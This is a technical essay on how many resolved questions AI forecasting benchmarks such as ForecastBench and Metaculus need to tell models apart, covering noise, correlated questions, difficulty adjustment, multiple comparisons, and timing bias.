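Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own simulation was less noisy than the fixed disagreement implies. Over about 350 predictions, the best simulated agent had an edge of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, which gives a σ of about 0.067. They estimate that detecting edges between 0.003 and 0.008 would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions, but with the simulation's noise it would take about 440 to 3,100. The noise in simulated agents may differ from the noise in real ones, so it makes sense to measure σ on the first few hundred resolved questions before deciding how many more to collect.

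### Two imperfect models

All real models make forecasting errors, and a newer model's are usually slightly smaller. Suppose model B's forecasts miss the true probability by 0.15 and model A's by 0.14, measured as root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). Aldous shows that the expected gap in their Brier scores is the difference between the squares of these errors. Model A's 7% smaller error therefore improves its expected Brier score by only 0.0225 − 0.0196 = 0.0029.

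How many questions it takes to detect the gap depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average squared disagreement is

0.15² + 0.14² − 2ρ × 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.0421 − 0.042ρ.

The correlation doesn't change the gap, which stays at 0.0029, but it does affect the noise. The noise depends on how far apart the forecasts are, and models with similar errors give similar forecasts. The next table assumes that *q*(1 − *q*) averages 0.15 and that the errors follow a bell curve with no overall bias. It also includes the variation in the expected difference from question to question.

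| Correlation of errors | Typical disagreement (percentage points) | σ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5 | 0.164 | about 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 0.118 | about 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.054 | about 2,200 |
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.019 | about 270 |

Detecting the same difference in skill can thus take 20,000 questions or a few hundred. In the bottom row both models have large errors, nearly always in the same direction, and model A's are slightly smaller, so few outcomes favour model B by luck. The two models that copied the market price also made similar forecasts, but comparing them was hopeless because the price was exactly right, which left almost no difference in skill to detect.

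Errors probably correlate in practice. Aldous calls the assumption of independent errors a serious weakness of the simulated tournaments, because contestants who judge the same evidence will tend to err in the same direction. Language models share the day's news and much of their training text.

The correlation ρ is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports that, on events after their training data ended, the squared errors of four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, and that the average between Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen models was 0.53. These are correlations between scores, and a surprising outcome worsens every model's score at once, so two models with independent errors would still have correlated scores. The practical approach is to calculate σ directly from the results, without estimating ρ.

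### The noise in published comparisons

A published 95% confidence interval for a paired difference extends about 1.96σ/√*n* on each side, so a reader can calculate σ from the interval and the number of questions. The σ of 0.065 used above comes from FutureSearch's interval of ±0.003. Halving that interval would take about 7,200 questions, four times as many as FutureSearch had.

Some papers report how often one model wins in bootstrap samples, which serves the same purpose. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155. Their separate confidence intervals overlapped heavily, but GPT-5 scored better in 99.1% of the bootstrap samples. That implies a lead of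 2.37 standard errors and a σ of about 0.10.

The last column below shows how many questions would be needed to detect the same gap of 0.01 at each level of noise. All estimates of σ are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Comparison | Source | Questions | Measured gap | Implied σ | Questions needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system and Claude Opus 4.8 | FutureSearch | 1,810 | 0.010 | 0.065 | about 260 |
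| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 | 0.006 | 0.10 | about 600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with and without extra research | Bosse and colleagues | 500 | 0.009 | 0.13 | about 1,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | 1,152 | 0.004 | 0.13 | about 1,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 | *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | 1,501 | 0.009 | 0.16 | about 1,500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | 1,502 | 0.024 | 0.21 | about 2,700 |

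The comparisons were noisiest when the models saw only the question and could not search the web. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini both worked from research that GPT-5 had gathered. Shared evidence may reduce the noise by making forecasts more similar, but the studies also used different models and questions, and FutureSearch's score includes numeric questions.

The Qwen pair had the most noise but was still easy to separate because its gap was so large. Extra research, which involved breaking each question into smaller ones, gave Gemini 3 Pro a larger lead over its original version than GPT-5 had over GPT-5 Mini. But with only 500 questions, the improved version was ahead in 94.4% of bootstrap samples, just short of the usual 95% standard for a one-sided test.

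### Where a leaderboard stops separating models

With about 1,400 questions, a benchmark can distinguish generations of models but often not the models within a generation. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine AI agents on 1,430 binary questions that had already resolved. Of the 36 possible pairs, 22 differed significantly. Claude Opus 5 was clearly first. The next four agents had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, and no two of them differed significantly.

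This is roughly what the formula predicts. The smallest gap that a two-sided test on 1,430 questions has an 80% chance of detecting is 0.005 if σ = 0.065 and 0.007 if σ = 0.10. The gaps between the four agents were smaller than that.

FutureSearch found an even closer pair on its full set of about 1,900 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, with a p-value of 0.85. These figures imply a σ of about 0.12. FutureSearch remarks that this tie would persist on a set several times larger. That understates the size needed, because if the real gap is 0.0005, detecting it would take about 330,000 questions, more than 170 times as many as the company had.

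Leaderboards also compare many pairs at once. If nine agents were equally good, testing all 36 pairs at the 5% level would still produce about two false positives on average. Luck can't explain all 22 differences, but one or two of them could be false positives. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 36 two-sided tests, it raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 4.04, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed for each pair.

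The problem grows with the number of entries compared. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices they were given. If every entry had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would have looked significantly worse by chance. In fact 437 did, so the general conclusion that most entries were worse than the market holds, even though some individual results may be wrong.

With fewer questions, the choice of test can decide the result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares five ways of organising a team of language models, using 94 prediction markets. Bootstrap intervals excluded zero for three of the ten pairs, but paired t-tests on the same three pairs gave p-values of about 0.08, and no pair passed a Bonferroni correction. Using four times as many markets would have been a better remedy than choosing between the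 tests.

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly and stopping as soon as the lead looks significant also produces false alarms, because each check is another chance for a lead to look significant by luck. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes tests that remain valid no matter how often someone checks. In its example, these tests roughly doubled the threshold for significance.

Testing a general claim about models sometimes takes less data than comparing two of them. In its spring 2026 season, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort. The higher-effort version scored better in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. The pairs are not fully independent because they answered the same questions, but the pattern is better evidence about reasoning effort in general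 than most of the single comparisons could be.

### Bots against professional forecasters

In several seasons of Metaculus' contest between AI systems and people, a team of ten professional forecasters has answered some of the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. A team's forecast on a binary question is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so good luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

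The results are in head-to-head points, which are 100 times the difference in log score. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points (95% interval 11.41 to 28.63), which means that the professionals had given, on average, about 22% more probability to what happened. In spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points, or about 1.3% more probability from the professionals, and the interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

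| Season | Shared questions | Bots' score against professionals | Implied σ | Questions needed for a gap that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | 42 points | about 27 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | 18 points | about 1,300 |

The 93 questions were more than enough to show the 20-point gap (p = 0.00001). Confirming a 1.25-point gap would take about 1,300 questions with a one-sided test or 1,700 with a two-sided test, and Metaculus had 99.

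Between these two seasons, the gap became 16 times smaller and the number of questions needed rose by a factor of about 48. If the noise had stayed at 42 points, the number would have risen by a factor of 16², or 256, to about 6,900. But the noise fell too, presumably because the teams' forecasts had moved closer together. The increase is between the factor of 16 expected under an inverse rule and the 256 expected under an inverse-square rule, though the seasons had different questions and bots, and the 1.25 is a rough estimate.

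The estimate is too rough to treat 1,300 as the number of questions that will settle the matter. If the professionals' real lead was 4.87 points, at the edge of the interval, fewer than 90 questions would have been enough for 80% power, and if they had no lead, no number of questions would confirm one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* likewise says that designers can use a measured gap to work out how large a benchmark must be to detect gaps of that size, but not to establish whether this particular ranking is true. For planning, it is better to start from the smallest gap that would matter.

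Splitting a small sample into parts makes the estimates even less precise. On the nine multiple-choice questions of spring 2026, the bots trailed by 5.02 points. With a σ of 18, the standard error on nine questions is 6 points, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain.

The professionals also scored better on 64% of all the shared questions. That would be significant in a test that only counted wins (p < 0.01), but the bots' larger winning margins nearly offset it.

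### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because there were too few questions, and the p-value doesn't show which. After the spring season, Metaculus warned readers not to mistake the result for a tie, since the data were too sparse to conclude that the real difference was zero.

A made-up example shows how a high p-value can mislead. Suppose that in another season the professionals led by only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 3 points. The p-value would be about 0.93, higher than in the spring, but the data would do less to rule out a large difference between the teams, because the 95% interval would extend about 6 points on each side, compared with 3.6 in the spring.

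To show that two models are about equally good, the analyst must choose a margin before seeing the scores and then check that the whole interval fits inside it. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would pass and the made-up one would fail. The margin needs a justification. For example, it could be the smallest difference that would change which model a company buys.

Showing that two models are within a given margin of each other takes more questions than detecting a difference of that size. The usual standard is an 80% chance that the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the margin. If the models are exactly equal and the margin is 0.01 Brier points, meeting that standard takes about 360 questions when σ is 0.065 and 1,900 when σ is 0.15. Both figures are 39% higher than those in the first table for detecting a gap of 0.01. Showing that the bot and professional teams of spring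 2026 were within 1.25 points of each other would take about 1,800 questions.

The same caution applies to comparisons with superforecasters. Dominus quotes ForecastBench's tests of whether AI entries were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, which gave p-values of 0.41 for an entry called Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute considers such results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. But they are also consistent with a modest lead that the benchmark was too small to detect.

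A difference between forecasters can matter even if a test on 100 questions would probably miss it. A reader of Metaculus' simulation suggested that such a gap might not be worth worrying about, and the author replied that a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points is worse in a way that matters. The formula puts this forecaster 0.01 Brier points behind a perfect one if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test on 100 questions would then detect the gap only about a third of the time. FutureSearch also regards a lasting edge of 0.01 as substantial, because on questions with a market price it can decide whether to buy or sell.

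If two models cost the same and there is no other information, the one with the better score is the better choice for someone who has to decide today, even with a p-value of 0.4. But if the leader costs four times as much, the buyer needs to know how large its advantage is, and the confidence interval is more useful for that than the ranking.

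## Why a count of resolved questions overstates the evidence

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent questions that both models answered, and the formula assumes nobody picked the two models because of their scores. A live benchmark can list thousands of resolved questions for a model without meeting any of these conditions.

### Questions that move together

ForecastBench includes questions on whether a company's share price will be above its current level in a week, a month, three months, and at longer intervals up to ten years. If the price jumps the day after the forecasts are due, the first few answers will probably all be yes. A model that gave low probabilities of a rise will then score poorly on each of those questions because of a single mistake.

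Suppose the questions fall into groups of *m*, and let ρ be the correlation between the paired score differences on any two questions in the same group. The sum of a group's differences has a variance of

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For independent questions the variance would be *m*σ², so the bracket measures how much the grouping inflates it. Dividing the count by the bracket gives the effective number of questions:

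effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to 250 data series with eight resolution dates each, or 2,000 forecasts. The last column gives the smallest skill gap that a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting if σ is 0.15.

| ρ within a series | Effective number of questions | Smallest detectable gap (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | about 1,180 | 0.011 |
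| 0.3 | about 645 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | about 440 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.024 |

When ρ is 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times what it would be if all 2,000 forecasts were independent. An analyst who assumes independence therefore gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.1, or 1.76. A one-sided test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would then give them about 18% of the time.

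The formula uses the correlation between score differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between outcomes. Suppose model A gives every share a 55% chance of rising and model B gives every share 50%. The Brier difference on each question then depends only on whether that share rose, so the differences are exactly as correlated as the outcomes, and a week in which most shares fall worsens model A's score relative to model B's on most questions. If model A instead gives some shares 55% and others 45%, chosen without regard to how the shares move together, the differences are uncorrelated. The same set of questions can therefore provide a lot of evidence for comparing one pair of models and very little for comparing another.

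Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of questions in a large group. If all 250 dataset questions in a round share a ρ of 0.05, perhaps because they all depend on the same month's news, they count as about 19 independent questions. Adding more questions to that round could never raise the number above 20, because a group's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. A second round in a different month would increase the effective number of questions more than making the first round ten times larger.

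### Resampling whole groups

Analysts can allow for the correlation without estimating it by using a grouped bootstrap, which draws whole series instead of single questions. If one mistake affected eight forecasts in a series, all eight are then drawn or left out together.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting agent on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds. Half were dataset questions, and those 200 produced 591 outcomes because about three dates had resolved for each. Murphy compared versions of the agent with each other using the grouped bootstrap, which keeps a question's dates together. The comparisons with rival systems used the ordinary bootstrap, which draws outcomes one at a time and, as Murphy acknowledges, ignores the dependence between dates.

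With three dates per question and a ρ of 0.3, that choice makes the standard error on dataset questions too small by a factor of about 1.26. The agent's lead over Cassi, one of the top ForecastBench entries, was significant on those questions at p < 0.001. With the standard error corrected, the lead would still be significant at p < 0.01, but a result with a p-value just under 0.05 would no longer be significant.

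Groups can also be related to each other. Only 355 of Murphy's 400 questions are distinct, because some came up in both rounds. Resampling by question and date treats these repeats as unrelated. The weather questions ask whether it will be warmer at a French weather station on a later date than on the day of the forecast. Murphy found an average correlation of 0.93 between temperatures at the 29 stations used. The correlation between score differences may well be lower, but one warm week in France can still determine the answers to many of these questions.

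Drawing all the weather questions of a round together would account for the correlation among the French ones, but it would leave few groups. Two rounds with five data sources each make ten groups, and a bootstrap with only ten groups gives unreliable intervals. Without more rounds, analysts have to choose between narrow groups, which understate the noise, and wide groups, which are too few to measure it.

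### Metaculus' question weights

In 2024 Metaculus proposed a different remedy, weighting each question. It had asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular mpox strain before 1 January 2025. If the strain spread, many of the questions would resolve yes, and if it stayed contained, most would resolve no. Because the countries differ, the set provides more evidence than one question, but much less than 15 independent questions would.

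The ideal weight for a question in a group of *m* is 1/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. These weights add up to the effective number of questions, and under this simple model of correlation no other weighted average is more precise. Metaculus gives each of *N* logically related questions a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1) instead of estimating ρ. When it repeats a question, it gives the second asking a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The last column below shows the value of ρ at which the logarithmic formula gives the ideal weights.

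| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |

A large group of questions may be more varied than a pair, but Metaculus did not derive this steep fall in ρ from data. It chose the formula because the weights seemed reasonable for small groups. The mpox questions would count as 3.75 questions under the formula, but as fewer than 2 if their ρ were 0.5.

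In the 2024 tournament, about 40% of the questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 questions counted as roughly 70. Metaculus uses the total weight instead of the number of questions to calculate standard errors. The weights also changed the rankings. A bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these swings as a sign that the leaderboard was still noisy.

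People can reasonably disagree about which questions are related and how closely. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can also choose them to improve a preferred model's rank, which is a good reason to fix the weights when the questions open, as Metaculus planned to do from the following season. The weights apply only within recognised groups of questions. A question about a central bank and one about an election may depend on the same economic shock, yet both keep their full weight. Metaculus acknowledges that its method does not capture every correlation between questions.

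### Models that answered different questions

Murphy's agent had a Brier Index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5, a gap of 2.8 points. But Grok had entered only the harder of the two rounds. On the questions that both systems answered, the gap was 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.51.

Scores can vary far more between questions than between models. Murphy ran 12 versions of the agent on the same 400 questions and split the variation in their scores by cause. The choice of question accounted for 62% of it and the choice of version for 2.7%. The rest came from differences between repeated runs and from versions that did unusually well or badly on particular questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven models' scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, but notes that seven models are barely enough to estimate the model's share.

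The questions in one round can also be easier on average than those in another. Murphy later ran the agent on every ForecastBench question it could fairly have been asked, a total of 23,150 outcomes from 14 rounds. It had an index of about 69, compared with about 72 on the two rounds in the main study. By comparison, Kučinskas and colleagues found that the best language models improved by 2.4 index points between October 2024 and October 2025. A model that entered in an easy month could therefore appear to be a year ahead of an equally good one. More outcomes from the same easy rounds would make the misleading score look more precise.

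The most reliable remedy is to compare models only on the questions they have in common, but models released more than a few months apart may have very few.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment has a simple formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty.

The average difficulty is the same for every forecaster, so it shifts all the scores without changing their order. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the event happened, a price of 90% gives a difficulty of 0.01, and a price of 30% gives 0.49.

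Suppose model A answers a set of easy questions and gets an average score of 0.05, where lower is better, while the market price scores 0.04 on the same questions. Model B answers a harder set and scores 0.15, while the market scores 0.16. Model A's raw score is better by 0.10. But model A did worse than the market by 0.01 and model B did better by 0.01, so model B leads by 0.02 after subtracting the market's score from each model's.

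When two models have forecast different questions, each can be compared with the market on the questions it answered. This is fairer than comparing their raw scores, but noisier than comparing the models on the same questions, because each model's difference from the market has its own chance error and the two errors add up. If the noise is 0.15 per question whether a model is compared with the market or with the other model, each model needs twice as many resolved questions as it would if both had answered the same ones.

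Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, in which each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and a leftover error. The simplified example below has three models and two rounds.

| Average Brier score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | did not take part |
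| Model B | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Model C | did not take part | 0.11 |

Model C's raw average is 0.09 better than model A's. Model B took part in both rounds and scored 0.06 better in the second, which suggests that the second round was easier by that amount. Subtracting 0.06 from the raw gap leaves model C ahead by 0.03. Adding the two direct comparisons gives the same answer, because model C beat model B by 0.01 and model B beat model A by 0.02.

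With hundreds of models and thousands of questions, nobody can work out the answer by inspection like this. Murphy describes an alternating procedure for fitting such a statistical model. It first takes each question's average score as its difficulty and measures every AI model against those difficulties. Then it recalculates the difficulties, allowing for the skill of the models that answered each question, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example, the estimated gap between models A and C is 0.015 after the first pass, 0.0225 after the second and 0.026 after the third, and it approaches 0.03 with further passes.

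The comparison between models A and C now depends entirely on model B. If model B was lucky in the second round, that round will seem easier than it was and model C will be underrated. Each further link in such a chain adds noise, and a confidence interval computed as if the estimated difficulties were exact will be too narrow. Murphy therefore considers it better to treat the difficulties as random quantities with their own uncertainty, although this made little difference in that study, where every version answered nearly every question.

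Model B must also be equally good in both rounds. A language model's knowledge becomes outdated after its training ends, so an old model may do worse on later questions and make them look harder than they are. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cut-off. This limits the problem, but a comparison across two years then has to link several generations of models.

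### How well the adjustment works

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its difficulty-adjusted score on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to the institute's technical report, as cited by Dominus, rankings by this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Two other methods that compare forecasters with a reference, Metaculus' peer score and a version of the Brier skill score, reached 0.81 and 0.78.

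This is a large improvement, but a rank correlation describes the whole field and can be high even when the top models are ranked wrongly. If a ranking of ten models puts the best one fourth and leaves the others in the right order, its correlation with the true ranking is 0.93. The institute also examined how stable the market rankings were and, according to Dominus, found that about 70% of the models in the top quarter were still there after 50 days.

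For market questions, the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that it does not hold. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher, so a forecaster who happened to get harder questions would receive too much credit. If the market's average score was 0.02 worse on one model's questions than on another's, the first model would gain about 0.0065 without being any better.

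The forecasts closest to the market's accuracy showed much less of this pattern. Dominus estimated that correcting for it would have a negligible effect on the superforecasters' adjusted score, changing it from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction could still matter for weaker entries or for those with a less typical mix of questions.

### The superforecasters of July 2024

The comparison between AI models and superforecasters depends most on the difficulty adjustment. ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and no current model answered those questions. Bastani and colleagues already noted in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters and that the comparison was extrapolated entirely through models in between.

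In August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. The two types count equally towards the overall score, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question, and the total of 578 is a poor guide to the score's precision. Murphy reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, when 56 market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' 95% interval ran from 76.3 to 85.8 on market questions and from 62.6 to 65.2 on dataset questions. Converted to Brier scores, these intervals are 0.036 and 0.019 wide. The market questions were a tenth of the total but contributed nearly four fifths of the variance in the overall score. Even unlimited dataset questions would have narrowed the overall interval by only about a tenth.

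The superforecasters' published market score has also changed, although their forecasts have not. Their adjusted score is −0.0173, which means they beat the market by 0.0173. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions resolved so far to this score, then converts the sum to the Brier Index. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026.

| | 9 April 2026 | August 2026 |
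|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Sum | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Brier Index of the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters lost 4.7 index points because the questions other forecasters were answering had become harder for the market. Their lead over the market price shrank too, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the square root in the index compresses differences between larger Brier scores.

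Index values from different dates therefore cannot be compared. In April, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, correctly gave the scores as 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. In August, the leaderboard showed 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for a newer entry from Cassi. Comparing April's human score with August's AI score would put AI 3.7 points behind, although it led by 1.0 point on the August leaderboard. Dominus recommends publishing the score relative to the market, which does not drift.

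That one-point lead is also weak evidence. Cassi's score relative to the market was −0.0220, so its lead over the superforecasters was 0.0047. The confidence intervals that Dominus gives for the two scores imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference. If 0.0047 were the true gap, we would need about 43 times as many resolved questions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

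Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) also objects that the superforecasters faced the dataset questions without warning and under severe time pressure, while AI developers now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but the point is fair. No statistical adjustment can correct for this difference in preparation, including difficulty estimates, which only account for how hard the questions are.

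New human forecasts would help more, because models that enter the same round can be compared with people directly, on shared questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* predicts that a new round like the last one will only postpone the problem. It is right that the new forecasts will age as well, but the direct comparison will stay valid however old it gets. The Forecasting Research Institute itself cautioned that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, but it does not appear to have published any results from its planned autumn round by early December 2026. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, still citing the July post as the ForecastBench evidence.

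### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus' comparison of 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price found that most were significantly worse. Two were significantly better, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie: Cassi's entry of May 2026 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017).

These p-values would be impressive in a study of one forecaster, but 90 entries here might have been about as good as the market, leaving aside the 437 that were clearly worse. Two of the 90 appeared clearly better than the market. Luck alone would produce about that many if all 90 were exactly as good as the market, since a 95% interval misses in that direction 2.5% of the time.

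Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which here limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. With 527 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/527, or 0.000095, the second smallest below twice that, the third below three times that, and so on. By this test, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would have passed only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low.

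Dominus ran the procedure separately for winners and losers. If all the results had gone into one list as two-sided tests, the hundreds of clear losers would have relaxed the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. But a 5% share of false positives among about 440 results allows about 22 errors, and the two winners could easily be among them, so separate lists are the right choice for testing whether an entry beats the market.

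The correction also makes it harder to detect entries that really do beat the market. A significance threshold of 0.000095 requires a lead of 3.73 standard errors instead of 1.645, which raises the number of questions needed for 80% power by a factor of about 3.4. The test also compares entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is harder to beat than the price in the prompts. The price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 on 3,175 questions. An entry could therefore improve on the price in its prompt and still fail the test. So the analysis gives no good evidence that any entry beats the market, but it cannot rule out that a few do.

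Dominus argues that it is fair to interpret the two p-values without correction because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters weeks before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the market leaderboard, and that ranking was based largely on the same outcomes that Dominus later tested. Naming an entry in advance removes the effect of selection only if the test uses outcomes that did not influence the choice.

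Metaculus avoids this problem in its contest between bots and professionals because it picks the bot team on separate questions. In the summer 2026 season described by Wilson, 274 bots took part. If every bot had been exactly as good as the professionals, about seven would have appeared significantly better by chance in separate tests. Comparing the ten-bot team with the professionals is a single test, so it needs no correction. However, the result applies to the team and does not show whether any particular bot is as good as the professionals.

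### Why the winner may not be the best forecaster

The entry with the best mix of skill and luck finishes first on a leaderboard, and in a large field luck can matter more. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, so the best ones knew the true probabilities almost exactly. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

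Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over 100 questions, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Among a hundred such contestants, about 15 will finish ahead. The most accurate contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while the forecasts of less accurate contestants vary widely, and a few of these contestants happen to err in the direction of the actual outcomes.

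More questions reduce the problem, but beating many rivals takes far more questions than beating one. In the 50% example, the perfect forecaster needs about 70 questions to have an 80% chance of beating one rival with 10-point errors, and about 1,000 to have the same chance of beating 299 such rivals at once.

The result is less extreme when nobody is close to perfect. Aldous repeated the simulation with errors ranging from 5 to 35 points, then from 10 to 40 and from 15 to 45. As the best contestants became less accurate, better forecasters became more likely to win than worse ones, but the winners still came from well beyond the handful of best forecasters. Real models probably share many of their errors, so a field of 300 contains fewer independent chances of a lucky run than the simulation assumes, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. When most entries stay close to the market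 price, those that depart from it are the most likely to finish first or last.

Testing a winner on new questions shows whether the win was luck. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, the organisers picked the top performers each year and put them into elite teams of "superforecasters". If these people had only been lucky, their accuracy would have dropped the following year. Aldous quotes the organisers' finding that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of new questions, two years in a row. The organisers could run this test because the people they had picked were still taking part a year later.

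## Which questions resolve first, and how that tilts the comparison

The questions that have resolved so far are not a random sample of the questions in a benchmark. Questions about next week resolve before questions about next year. A question on whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it happens. Some kinds of question, such as those about share prices, also resolve sooner than others. Any of these patterns can put the wrong model ahead on an early leaderboard, and collecting more questions of the same kind won't fix it.

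### Short horizons get scored first

Suppose a benchmark asks *r* questions a week, each about a fixed date, and the resolution delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 weeks. This distribution has many short delays and a few very long ones. The chance that a question has resolved *s* weeks after the forecast is 1 − e^(−*s*/8). Adding up this chance over every question asked so far gives the number resolved by week *t*:

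*r*[*t* − 8(1 − e^(−*t*/8))].

The table applies the formula to 125 questions a week.

| Week | Questions asked | Questions resolved | Mean delay of resolved questions | Share with a delay over 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 750 | about 220 | 1.8 weeks | 0% |
| 12 | 1,500 | about 720 | 3.1 weeks | 5% |
| 26 | 3,250 | about 2,300 | 5.1 weeks | 22% |
| 52 | 6,500 | about 5,500 | 6.6 weeks | 30% |
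| All questions, eventually | | | 8 weeks | 37% |

By week 12 nearly half the questions have resolved, but those have a mean delay of only 3.1 weeks. A question with a ten-week delay can have resolved by then only if the benchmark asked it in the first two weeks. Questions with long delays are still underrepresented after a full year.

Suppose model A is slightly better on questions with delays of up to 8 weeks, and model B is much better on the rest. The first two rows below show invented Brier scores, and the other rows combine them using the shares above.

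| Questions scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay up to 8 weeks | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Delay over 8 weeks | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| Resolved by week 12 | 0.155 | 0.162 |
| Resolved by week 52 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| All questions | 0.183 | 0.175 |

Model B is better overall by 0.008, but model A leads by 0.007 at week 12 and stays ahead until about week 24. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, a one-sided test at week 12 has a 62% chance of finding model A significantly better. Doubling the number of questions asked each week would raise the chance of this wrong conclusion to 87%.

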